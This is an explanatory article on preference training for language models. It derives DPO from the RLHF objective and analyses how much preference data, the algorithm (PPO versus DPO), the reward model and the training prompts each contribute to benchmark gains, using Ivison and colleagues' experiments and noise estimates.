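# How much preference data, the reward model and the optimization algorithm each contribute to alignment gains

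## What are the parts of preference training, and where do DPO and PPO differ?

In preference training, developers adjust a language model using judgments about which of two responses to a prompt is better. This happens after pretraining on large amounts of text and, usually, after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. ChatGPT, Claude and Llama 3 have all gone through some version of it. The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a second network, the reward model, to score responses. They then train the language model to produce responses that score well, using a reinforcement-learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the language model directly on the judgments, with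 no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning.

PPO often performs slightly better than DPO, but switching from one to the other changes more than the algorithm, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the algorithm itself. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides preference training into preference data, the reward model, the learning algorithm and the prompts used to train the policy, and examines how much each contributes.

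### From preference pairs to a reward model

Preference training uses preference pairs: a prompt with two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. The labels can come from people or from another AI model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues set the pattern for most later RLHF work in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers to about 13,000 prompts to produce a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. Labellers then ranked four to nine responses to each of a further 33,000 prompts. This is an efficient way to collect comparisons, because a ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. However, the labels are noisy, and two labellers agreed only about 73% of the time.

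Turning such choices into scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and makes the probability that a labeller picks one response over another depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

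Equal scores give a 50% chance either way. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

An explicit reward model is a network that estimates these hidden scores. Developers typically copy the SFT model and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number. They then train it to make the labellers' actual choices probable. With $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one, the loss is

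$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the dataset. The loss shrinks as the chosen response pulls ahead. Only the difference counts, so adding the same constant to every score for a given prompt changes nothing. That piece of slack looks like a nuisance here, but DPO depends on it.

### What PPO maximizes

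In the second stage of RLHF the labelled pairs drop out of sight. The language model in training, which reinforcement learning calls the policy and treats as a probability distribution $\pi$ over responses, receives a prompt and writes its own response. The reward model scores it. Training then aims to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

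The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second is the KL penalty, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen network that is usually the SFT model. It is computed by averaging $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over those same responses, and $\beta$ sets its strength. The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only on responses somewhat like those it was trained on. Without it, the policy can produce strange text that happens to score well, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

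Text consists of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), so developers cannot simply differentiate the reward through the sampling step with respect to the policy's parameters. PPO works without that derivative. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) developed it on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. It alternates between sampling a batch of behaviour from the policy and updating the policy on that batch. In the language version that Ivison and colleagues used, the reward model's score arrives at the last token of the response, while the KL penalty applies at every token. Another network, the value model, estimates at each point how much reward is still to come. The update makes a token more likely if the outcome beats the estimate and less likely if it falls short. PPO also clips the updates, so that once a token's probability has moved about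 20% in the favoured direction from its value when the batch was sampled, moving it further does not improve the objective. This limits each update, whereas the KL penalty limits how far the policy moves over the whole run. On the robot tasks, removing clipping and any substitute penalty lowered Schulman and colleagues' normalized score from 0.82 to −0.39, on a scale where random behaviour scores zero.

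PPO takes much longer to run than DPO. It involves a policy, a reference model, a reward model and a value model, and sampling new responses took more than 95% of the training time in Ivison and colleagues' runs. One of their PPO runs, on about 61,000 prompts, took three days, plus ten hours for the reward model. DPO on the same dataset took nine hours.

### Deriving DPO from the same objective

DPO starts from exactly the objective above and solves it on paper. For a single prompt, write the KL penalty as an average, divide everything by $-\beta$ and move the reward inside the logarithm. Maximizing the objective is then the same as minimizing

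$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log w(x,y)\big], \qquad w(x,y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The weight $w(x,y)$ is the reference model's probability for a response, multiplied by a factor that grows with the response's reward. If the weights of all possible responses summed to one, the whole expression would be a KL divergence, which is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical. They do not sum to one, but dividing them by their total, the partition function $Z(x) = \sum_y w(x,y)$, fixes that. $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt and not on the policy, so the division has no effect on which policy is best. The best policy therefore gives each response its normalized weight:

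$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Lowering $\beta$ makes the optimal policy favor higher-reward responses more strongly. Suppose the reference model gives two responses a probability of one half each, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy picks the better response 73% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$, it does so 88% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.1$, almost always.

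Researchers knew this formula before DPO. It was of little practical use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around. Write $\ell_{\pi}(x,y)$ for the log ratio $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which measures how much more likely a policy $\pi$ makes a response than the reference model does. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward then gives

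$$r(x,y) = \beta\, \ell_{\pi^*}(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward sum is still there, but it is now a constant that both responses to the same prompt share. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the constant cancels. What remains contains nothing but probabilities that the two language models can compute. Put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the unknown optimum, fit it to the labellers' choices as before, and the result is the DPO loss:

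$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, \ell_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_c) - \beta\, \ell_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

This is the reward model loss again, with the network's score replaced by $\beta$ times a log ratio, which is called the implicit reward. DPO therefore still fits a reward model, but the same network is also the policy. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that any reward function can be written in this form, up to a constant for each prompt, as long as the reference model gives every response some probability. This proof does not settle whether two real training runs must arrive at the same policy.

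For example, suppose $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the original DPO code. Before training, the policy is identical to the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero, the modelled preference probability is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 and lowers that of the rejected one by 4, the chosen response becomes about seven times as likely and the rejected one about 1/55 as likely. The implicit rewards are then 0.2 and −0.4, a difference of 0.6, so the modelled preference probability rises to $\sigma(0.6)$, or about 0.65, and the loss falls to about 0.44.

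The pair also has less effect on the policy than it did at the start, because DPO weights each pair by the probability that the implicit reward still gives to the wrong answer, which has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.35. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a cruder method without this weighting, which just raised the probability of chosen responses and lowered that of rejected ones, the model filled its summaries of forum posts with the word "when", repeated many times.

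DPO's loss depends only on the margin between the two responses, so it would still be 0.44 if the chosen response's log-probability had fallen by 1 and the rejected one's by 7. Lambert, in *Lecture 6* of his RLHF course, points to a DPO run on a small Olmo model in which the margin widens while the chosen response's probability can drift down. Since probabilities sum to one, any probability that both responses lose must go to responses outside the pair, which no labeller has judged.

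### What changes when PPO replaces DPO

Set side by side, the two procedures differ in at least four ways.

1. **The reward.** PPO takes its scores from an explicit reward model, which can differ from the policy in size and in training data. Ivison and colleagues, for instance, trained a policy with 13 billion parameters against reward models with up to 70 billion. DPO's implicit reward comes from the policy and the reference model, so there is nothing separate to enlarge.

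2. **The responses.** PPO learns from on-policy data, meaning responses that the current policy has just written. DPO learns from offline data, which exists before training starts. In the original DPO recipe the SFT model writes the responses for the pairs, but developers often reuse public datasets in which other models wrote them. Even when the SFT model did write them, the policy moves on during training and the pairs stay where they were.

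3. **The prompts.** PPO can train on any prompt at all, because the reward model supplies the score. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts without labels for this stage. DPO, in its standard form, can do nothing with a prompt that has no labelled pair.

4. **The loss, its regularization and its tuning.** PPO has clipping, a value model and a KL penalty that it measures on fresh samples. DPO has a classification loss in which $\beta$ does the restraining. The symbol is the same but the setting does not carry over: after separate searches, Ivison and colleagues settled on $\beta = 0.01$ and three passes over the data for DPO, and on $\beta = 0.05$ and one pass for most of their PPO runs. As Lambert explains it, DPO heads for an endpoint that the dataset and $\beta$ fix in advance, while reinforcement learning steers by each new batch.

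These differences also depend on one another. A better explicit reward model can help the policy only if it has responses to score, and unlabelled prompts can help only if something scores the responses to them. So the effects of each change, measured separately, won't necessarily add up to the total. For example, a larger reward model that helps under PPO may have no benefit under standard DPO, which doesn't use an explicit reward model.

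It is therefore hard to infer the cause of a raw difference in scores, because several changes contributed to it. Two published comparisons differ on which method scores higher, and neither isolates the optimizer's effect. On summaries of Reddit posts, Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each model's output with human-written summaries, and DPO won 61% of the time and PPO 57%. PPO had extra unlabelled prompts in that experiment, and DPO's $\beta$ had received almost no tuning, which should have favoured PPO if anything. However, the preference pairs came from a model much like the one being trained, which may have reduced DPO's disadvantage from lacking fresh responses. Ivison and colleagues, using different models, datasets and benchmarks, found PPO slightly ahead on average.

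The second comparison is more controlled, but it is easy to read too much into it. Ivison and colleagues describe the data as exactly the same for both methods. The labelled pairs and prompts were the same, but a footnote adds that PPO also trains on the responses it generates during training. Their design therefore removes the third difference but does not separate the effects of the other three. From here on, "the DPO–PPO gap" means the difference in score between a PPO-trained and a DPO-trained model that share a starting model and labelled data.

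Hybrid methods can further separate the effects of the data, the reward model and the algorithm. *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, describes online versions of DPO, in which the policy writes new responses during training and a judge labels them. If that judge is the same reward model that PPO uses, and the prompts also match, online DPO and PPO differ mainly in the loss and its tuning. Best-of-N sampling is also useful because it tests the reward model without training the policy. It draws N responses from the untrained policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

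### What the benchmarks measure

Ivison and colleagues report an average over six categories of skill, built from eleven benchmarks. That average can stay the same even when individual skills move several points in opposite directions, so it matters what earns points on the main tests.

- **GSM8K** is a set of grade-school maths word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, released 8,500 of them, with about 1,000 for testing. The score is the share of correct final answers.

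- **AlpacaEval 2** has GPT-4 Turbo compare a model's responses to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's own. The judge favours long answers: just asking the baseline model to be brief or detailed moved its win rate against its standard answers from 22.9% to 64.3%. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, introduced a statistical correction that narrowed this range to 41.9–51.6%.

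- **TruthfulQA** consists of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, designed it to catch models that repeat popular falsehoods. Ivison and colleagues count an answer only if it is both truthful and informative, so a model cannot score by declining to answer.

- **RewardBench** tests reward models, not policies. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, assembled prompts with a chosen and a rejected response, and the score is the share in which the reward model ranks the chosen one higher. Guessing gives 50%. The test accepts DPO-trained models as well, through their implicit reward. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, followed it with a harder version built on new human-written prompts, on which models score about 20 points lower on average.

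## How much does the result change when one part is varied at a time?

Ivison and colleagues started from one SFT model, changed the preference-training recipe step by step and scored every result on the same benchmarks. They ranked the data first, then the algorithm, then the reward model, and last the prompts for training the policy. This ranking has since become standard advice. In his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert places DPO and its relatives only "a hair behind" reinforcement learning and suggests changing the data before the loss.

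Lambert, who also worked on the study, had heard much larger figures for PPO's lead. He writes in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* that people had told him off the record that it was well over 5% on average, without settling which benchmarks that average covered.

### One starting model, eleven benchmarks

Every run in the main comparison starts from Tülu 2 13B, an SFT model with 13 billion parameters. The Allen Institute for AI made it by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 2 on a large and varied set of example answers. The six categories in Ivison and colleagues' average contain these benchmarks:

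- Factuality: MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.
- Reasoning: GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles and logic tasks.
- Coding: HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of short programming problems. The model gets ten attempts at each.
- Truthfulness: TruthfulQA.
- Safety: ToxiGen, which measures how often the model writes toxic text, and XSTest, which checks that it refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones that look similar.
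- Instruction following: two versions of AlpacaEval, and IFEval, which checks constraints such as a minimum word count.

The overall score averages the benchmarks within each category, then averages the six categories. TruthfulQA is alone in its category, so it has one sixth of the total weight, while AlpacaEval 2 has one eighteenth. A six-point gain on TruthfulQA therefore raises the overall score by one point, compared with a third of a point for the same gain on AlpacaEval 2.

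The comparison of DPO and PPO used five preference datasets. StackExchange pairs forum answers according to readers' votes. Chatbot Arena contains votes from members of the public who compared two anonymous chatbots. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's collection of human judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness. For Nectar and UltraFeedback, GPT-4 judged responses from a range of models.

Ivison and colleagues cut StackExchange, HH-RLHF and Nectar to 60,908 pairs each, the size of UltraFeedback. The Chatbot Arena set has only about 20,000. For PPO, they trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on the same pairs they used for DPO and took the policy's prompts from the same dataset. They ran each combination once.

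The settings for DPO and PPO were chosen in pilot runs on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, then used on all five datasets. The pilot runs covered three values of $\beta$ and three learning rates for DPO, and four values of $\beta$, several batch sizes and up to three passes over the prompts for PPO.

### The path from 56.8 to 62.8

The ranking is easiest to see in the sequence of changes that led to their best model.

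| Change to the recipe | Average score | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model, no preference training | 56.8 | |
| DPO on UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +4.2 |
| PPO instead of DPO | 62.2 | +1.2 |
| 70B reward model instead of 13B | 62.8 | +0.6 |
| Mixed prompts added for PPO | 62.4 | −0.4 |

The first step attributes the whole effect of preference training to the data, including whatever almost any reasonable dataset would have achieved. Lambert's account in Interconnects splits this gain into two parts. DPO on HH-RLHF, which he describes as the noisier dataset, raised the average by 1.3 points, and replacing HH-RLHF with UltraFeedback added another 2.9. The full HH-RLHF dataset is more than twice as large as UltraFeedback, so the 2.9 points did not come from having more pairs. This second gain is the better estimate of what improved data contributed, and it is still more than twice the gain from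 switching to PPO.

When Ivison and colleagues switched to a 70-billion-parameter reward model, they also lowered the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.0325, because they had found that PPO worked better with a weaker penalty when the reward model was large. With the 13B reward model, lowering $\beta$ reduced the overall average. The 0.6-point gain therefore reflects the combined effect of the larger reward model and the weaker penalty. Reasoning improved, but some other skills declined. The extra prompts, which the researchers had selected partly for maths and coding, ranked last because they slightly lowered the average.

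### Where PPO's lead comes from

The researchers repeated only the second step, from DPO to PPO, across several datasets. Each cell below gives the DPO score followed by the PPO score.

| Dataset | Factuality | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 55.4 | 47.8 | 45.1 | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| StackExchange | 55.3 → 55.1 | 47.8 → 47.8 | 42.4 → 46.4 | 56.2 → 54.2 | 92.0 → 92.6 | 46.7 → 47.4 | 56.7 → 57.3 |
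| Chatbot Arena | 55.4 → 55.2 | 50.2 → 49.2 | 45.9 → 46.4 | 58.5 → 55.8 | 67.3 → 79.4 | 50.8 → 49.7 | 54.7 → 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 55.2 → 54.9 | 47.6 → 48.6 | 44.2 → 45.9 | 60.0 → 58.0 | 93.4 → 92.8 | 46.6 → 47.0 | 57.8 → 57.9 |
| Nectar | 55.6 → 55.2 | 45.8 → 51.2 | 39.0 → 45.6 | 68.1 → 60.1 | 93.3 → 92.6 | 48.4 → 47.4 | 58.4 → 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 55.3 → 56.0 | 50.9 → 52.0 | 45.9 → 47.7 | 69.3 → 71.5 | 91.9 → 91.8 | 52.8 → 54.4 | 61.0 → 62.2 |
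| Mean difference | −0.1 | +1.3 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 | +0.1 | +0.7 |

PPO has the higher average on all five datasets, by a mean of 0.7 points, but most of that gap comes from a few large differences in single categories.

PPO's safety gain over DPO comes entirely from Chatbot Arena. Training on this dataset lowered the safety score from the SFT model's 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and 79.4 with PPO, so the drop with PPO was about half as large. On the other four datasets, PPO's safety score is 0.2 points below DPO's on average. The Chatbot Arena safety result is one of thirty comparisons, but it accounts for 0.4 of the 0.7 points in PPO's overall lead. Among models trained on Chatbot Arena, PPO averages 0.9 points below DPO in the other five categories.

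Nectar plays a similar part in reasoning, where PPO leads by 5.4 points. Across the other four datasets, the reasoning gap averages 0.3.

PPO's lead over DPO in coding is more consistent, appearing on all five datasets, but more than half of it comes from DPO making the model worse. The SFT model that both start from scores 45.1. Averaged over the datasets, the DPO models score 43.5 and the PPO models 46.4, so DPO's drop accounts for 1.6 points of the 2.9-point gap and PPO's gain for 1.3. DPO's largest drop was 6.1 points, on Nectar.

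Tuning may partly explain this. Ivison and colleagues settled on a small $\beta$ and three passes over the data without trying these settings on Nectar first. A stronger penalty might have preserved more of the model's coding ability, but the comparison includes no Nectar run that tests this. If a stronger penalty did help, part of PPO's apparent advantage would be due to a poor setting for DPO.

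On truthfulness, however, PPO scores an average of 2.5 points lower than DPO. It scores lower on four of the five datasets, by as much as 8.0 points on Nectar. Both methods improve on the SFT model's 56.6, with DPO averaging 62.4 and PPO 59.9. On Nectar, PPO is far ahead in reasoning and coding, so the two models' overall averages differ by only 0.3 points.

UltraFeedback is the exception to most of this. On that dataset, PPO leads in five of the six categories, including truthfulness, and its lead doesn't come from a large gain in just one of them. The recipe above also uses UltraFeedback, which is why its gain from PPO is 1.2 points, compared with a mean of 0.7 over the five datasets.

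In *Fine-tuning a “good” model with PPO*, a talk on the study, Lambert (2024) noted that the largest jump in this step was on AlpacaEval 2. That jump may overstate the improvement, because GPT-4 labelled the UltraFeedback pairs that trained the reward model and a version of GPT-4 also judges AlpacaEval, so PPO was optimizing for something close to what the benchmark rewards. Lambert found the PPO models "extremely yappy" despite their high scores. But AlpacaEval 2 has so little weight in the average that GPT-4's double role can explain only part of the 1.2 points. Lambert's slides include the takeaway "PPO gets the best model, but we don't know why".

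### Splitting the variation between data and algorithm

Ivison and colleagues did not calculate what share of the variation each factor accounts for, but their ten overall averages are enough to do it. Write $y_{da}$ for the average score with dataset $d$ and algorithm $a$, and use bars for means. The total squared deviation from the grand mean then splits exactly into three parts:

$$\sum_{d,a}(y_{da}-\bar y)^2 = 2\sum_d(\bar y_d-\bar y)^2 + 5\sum_a(\bar y_a-\bar y)^2 + \sum_{d,a}(y_{da}-\bar y_d-\bar y_a+\bar y)^2$$

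The left side is 44.8. On the right, the differences between datasets contribute 43.1 (about 96% of the total), the difference between algorithms 1.2 (about 3%), and the interaction 0.5 (about 1%). The interaction measures how much PPO's advantage changes from one dataset to another, but it also contains the noise of single runs.

A dataset's mean typically lies about 2.1 points from the grand mean, and an algorithm's mean lies 0.34 points from it, a ratio of about six to one. The ratio between the percentages is thirty to one because they are based on squared differences, which exaggerates the contrast.

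The split also changes a lot with the outcome measured. For coding scores alone, the same calculation attributes 43% to the dataset, 37% to the algorithm and 20% to the interaction. For reasoning, the figures are 52%, 12% and 35%. The algorithm looks unimportant in the overall average partly because PPO's gains in some categories offset its losses in truthfulness. Going by these ten runs, a developer who mainly wants a coding model has reason to care about the algorithm almost as much as the data.

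The gain attributed to each part also depends on the order in which the parts are changed. In the size-matched runs, DPO on HH-RLHF scores 57.8 and PPO on UltraFeedback scores 62.2, a difference of 4.4 points. Changing the data first adds 3.2 points, and then switching to PPO adds 1.2. If the switch to PPO comes first, it adds only 0.1, and changing the data then adds 4.3.

The experiment gives no reason to prefer one order over the other, and the published recipe uses the order that credits the algorithm with the larger gain. The recipe adds the reward model and the prompts at only one point each, so their gains can't be compared across orders. Measuring the effect of a 70B reward model on policies and preference pairs from a worse dataset would require a separate experiment.

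### A ranking depends on how far each part varies

The size of any factor's effect also depends on the range of options the experimenter tries. Ivison and colleagues varied the data very widely, running DPO on fourteen datasets, and the best and worst results were 9.5 points apart. The model trained on the worst dataset, a later release of Chatbot Arena data, scored 51.5, well below its score before any preference training. A developer could avoid most of that 9.5-point loss by skipping preference training, so choosing between serious candidates would produce a smaller gain.

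The choice between two good datasets matters much less. UltraFeedback beat the full Nectar dataset by 1.8 points, about 1.5 times PPO's 1.2-point gain on UltraFeedback. The 9.5-point range across datasets is about eight times that gain. Even within this one study, the advantage of the data over the algorithm depends on which datasets are compared.

The choice of dataset still explains more of the variation in the averages than the algorithm does after removing the best and worst datasets in the DPO–PPO comparison, UltraFeedback and Chatbot Arena. Among the remaining three, dataset choice accounts for about 91% of the variation and the algorithm for 6%. However, the total variation falls from 44.8 to 2.6. The three datasets' means lie within 1.6 points of one another, and PPO's average lead on them is 0.3 points.

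The algorithms covered a much narrower range. DPO and PPO aim at the same objective, and the researchers had tuned both, so the 3% share is the effect of replacing one good algorithm with another. The share would have been larger if the comparison had included a bad algorithm, or even a badly tuned PPO, because some runs that continued past one pass over the prompts collapsed entirely.

The measured effect of the reward model also depends on which reward models are compared. Ivison and colleagues compared a decent one with a larger one. If they had also tried one that scored responses at random, PPO would have had nothing useful to learn from, and the reward model might well have ranked as the most important part.

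A more recent experiment with different ranges produced a different order. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models on maths problems in about 240 runs, using a common codebase. In Li's "hierarchy of leverage", model size ranks first, at about 50 points on GSM8K, followed by the broad type of training (about 10), the choice between online and offline methods (about 9) and the exact loss function (about 1).

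The preference data isn't in this list, because Li kept it fixed. Model size comes first because the models ranged from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, whereas Ivison and colleagues used a 13B policy throughout their main comparison. (Lambert mentions that early attempts to move their PPO recipe to other base models had gone less well.)

The loss function ranks last, but that ranking depends on which losses count as typical options. Li trained 20 variants of DPO five times each at 1.5 billion parameters, and none beat the original by a statistically significant margin. One variant, SimPO, which drops the reference model and divides each response's log-probability by its length, was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. The choice of loss hardly matters if SimPO is excluded, but if it is included, a developer could lose more by picking the wrong loss than by picking the wrong type of training.

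The measured effect of the algorithm also depends on the benchmark. In Li's runs at 1.5 billion parameters, scores for five training methods spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K, the source of the training problems. They spanned only 0.5 points on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, and about 0.5 on three general reasoning benchmarks. An average over many benchmarks will therefore tend to make the algorithm look less important than a test of the trained skill would. Ivison and colleagues average over eleven benchmarks, and their datasets mostly contain general chat.

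The measured gain also depends on when training stops. When Ivison and colleagues ran PPO with the 70B reward model for three passes over the prompts, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose throughout, but GSM8K peaked after one pass and IFEval after half a pass. Someone who judged by AlpacaEval 2 alone would have trained for longer and reported a larger gain for PPO.

### How much of this could be noise?

Ivison and colleagues report single runs because of the cost, and they give two different scores for what they describe as the same PPO setup. PPO on UltraFeedback scores 62.2 in the main comparison, but the baseline with the same settings scores 61.7 in a side experiment on speeding up PPO. The 0.5-point difference may come from a second training run or from some change in the evaluation. Either way, it is nearly as large as the 0.6-point gain credited to the 70B reward model and larger than the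 0.4-point loss from adding prompts.

Two numbers give only a crude estimate of noise. If we treat them as two independent runs, the standard deviation is about 0.35 points per run and about 0.5 for the difference between two runs. A gap between two single runs would then need to be around 1 point for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The gains from the data are well above that, PPO's 1.2-point gain on UltraFeedback is slightly above it, and the gains from the reward model and prompt steps are below it. This evidence makes it reasonable to rank data first and the algorithm second, but it only weakly supports the third and fourth places.

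Evidence from other projects suggests that this estimate isn't too pessimistic. Li repeated training with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. On GSM8K, the standard deviation across runs was 0.2 to 1.8 points for most methods at 1.5 billion parameters, and 2.0 for DPO at 3 billion. Ivison and colleagues' weighted average covers eleven benchmarks, so it is steadier than any one of them. If each benchmark varied independently by about 1 point, the average would vary by about a third of a point, close to the 0.35 above.

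Li's first runs showed no variation between seeds because a software bug kept the seed from reaching the code that shuffles the data. Identical scores from repeated runs can therefore be a sign of a bug.

Researchers often quote an error bar that covers only the chance variation in which questions a benchmark contains. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a fine-tuning project in which that error was ±3.4 points for a test of 1,000 questions. Changing only the training seed produced roughly twice as much variation. The researchers had been comparing single runs, and concluded that they had been reporting differences too small for their measurements to resolve.

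For the DPO–PPO gap, the five datasets offer some protection against this, since they amount to five separate comparisons. A paired t-test compares the mean difference with the scatter of the individual differences. These are 0.6, 1.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.2 points, with a mean of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 0.51. Dividing the mean by its standard error gives

$$t = \frac{0.68}{0.51/\sqrt{5}} \approx 3.0$$

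With four degrees of freedom, this corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 1.3 points. Using 61.7 instead of 62.2 for UltraFeedback lowers the mean gap to 0.6 and barely changes the p-value. Leaving out Chatbot Arena, which has an unusual safety result, raises the p-value to about 0.11.

The scatter of 0.51 is also about what run-to-run noise of 0.35 would produce by itself. So there is no good evidence here that PPO's *overall* advantage really varies by dataset, even though the two methods clearly differ in individual categories.

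PPO probably has a small average advantage in this setup, between almost nothing and a little over one point. The t-test cannot detect an error that all five comparisons share. If the DPO settings were slightly worse than the PPO settings, every difference would shift in PPO's favour and the p-value would fall.

More runs would have helped, but PPO takes a long time to repeat. On UltraFeedback, it scored 1.2 points higher than DPO but took roughly 73 hours longer, including the reward model, on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips. Repeating the five PPO runs and their reward models twice more would have occupied such a cluster for about a month.

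## What in the preference data produces the gain?

Replacing one preference dataset with another changes at least five things at once: how often the labels are right, how good the chosen responses are, how much the two responses in a pair differ, which prompts the dataset covers and how many pairs it contains. Ivison and colleagues ranked the data first based on their experiments, but a developer can't tell from that ranking which of the five to pay for. Their prices differ a lot. Better labels need more careful annotators, and better chosen responses need a stronger model to write them, whereas almost any small model can supply worse rejected responses.

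### Fourteen datasets, one starting model

Ivison and colleagues ran DPO from the same SFT model on fourteen datasets, counting UltraFeedback twice because they tried two ways of choosing its pairs. The table shows four of the six skill categories.

| Dataset | Source | Pairs | Factuality | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | | | 55.4 | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
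| UltraFeedback (average of separate ratings) | synthetic | 60,908 | 55.3 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |
| UltraFeedback (single overall rating) | synthetic | 60,908 | 55.6 | 67.6 | 92.1 | 51.1 | 60.3 |
| Nectar | synthetic | 180,099 | 55.3 | 68.2 | 93.1 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
| HH-RLHF | human | 158,530 | 54.7 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | human | 9,270 | 55.2 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
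| StackExchange | web votes | 500,000 | 55.7 | 67.4 | 92.6 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| Capybara | synthetic | 7,563 | 55.2 | 57.5 | 91.5 | 46.1 | 57.2 |
| Orca Pairs | synthetic | 12,859 | 55.5 | 57.9 | 90.5 | 46.2 | 57.2 |
| SHP-2 | web votes | 500,000 | 55.4 | 62.2 | 90.4 | 45.6 | 56.9 |
| PRM800k (maths solutions) | human | 6,949 | 55.3 | 54.7 | 91.9 | 43.4 | 56.9 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 labels | synthetic | 19,465 | 55.3 | 57.7 | 89.5 | 46.3 | 56.9 |
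| AlpacaFarm, human labels | human | 9,686 | 55.3 | 56.1 | 90.7 | 44.5 | 56.2 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | human | 20,465 | 55.4 | 58.5 | 67.3 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | human | 34,269 | 55.7 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |

With the better version of UltraFeedback, truthfulness rose by 12.7 points and instruction following by 8.6. These two increases account for about 85% of the 4.2-point gain in the overall average. Factuality stayed within 0.7 points of the SFT model's score on every dataset. Ivison and colleagues conclude that existing preference data mainly improve chat-related abilities and style, and that the model learns few new facts from them.

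The models trained on the two Chatbot Arena datasets finish last because their safety scores fell. Those drops took 4.1 and 5.6 points off their averages, and without them both models would have beaten the SFT model. Ivison and colleagues suspect that the volunteers who voted generally preferred more toxic responses. If so, the labels record the voters' preferences correctly, but training on them lowers the safety score, so careless voting need not be the cause.

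HelpSteer matches HH-RLHF with about one seventeenth as many pairs, but this is weak evidence that the amount of data matters little, because the two datasets differ in nearly every other respect too. The researchers ran a cleaner test by cutting three large datasets to 60,908 pairs. The average score fell by 1.1 points for StackExchange, 0.8 for Nectar and 0.3 for HH-RLHF. Truthfulness fell by 11.2 points for StackExchange and 5.6 for HH-RLHF, but by only 0.1 for Nectar. Every DPO run made three passes over its data, so a smaller dataset also meant shorter training, and these runs can't separate the two effects.

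### Taking UltraFeedback apart

To find out why UltraFeedback did so well, Ivison and colleagues trained on parts of it. They sorted the 17 models that wrote its responses into three groups by the average rating GPT-4 gave them, which ran from 4.50 for GPT-4 itself to 2.57 for Falcon-40B. Within each group, they took the highest-rated response to a prompt as chosen and a random lower-rated one as rejected. They also trained separately on the prompts from each original source.

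| Part of UltraFeedback | Pairs | Truthfulness | Instruction following | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60,908 | 69.3 | 52.8 | 61.0 |
| Strong generating models | 10,000 | 58.9 | 47.6 | 57.3 |
| Middling generating models | 10,000 | 60.6 | 48.2 | 58.1 |
| Weak generating models | 10,000 | 60.5 | 46.2 | 57.5 |
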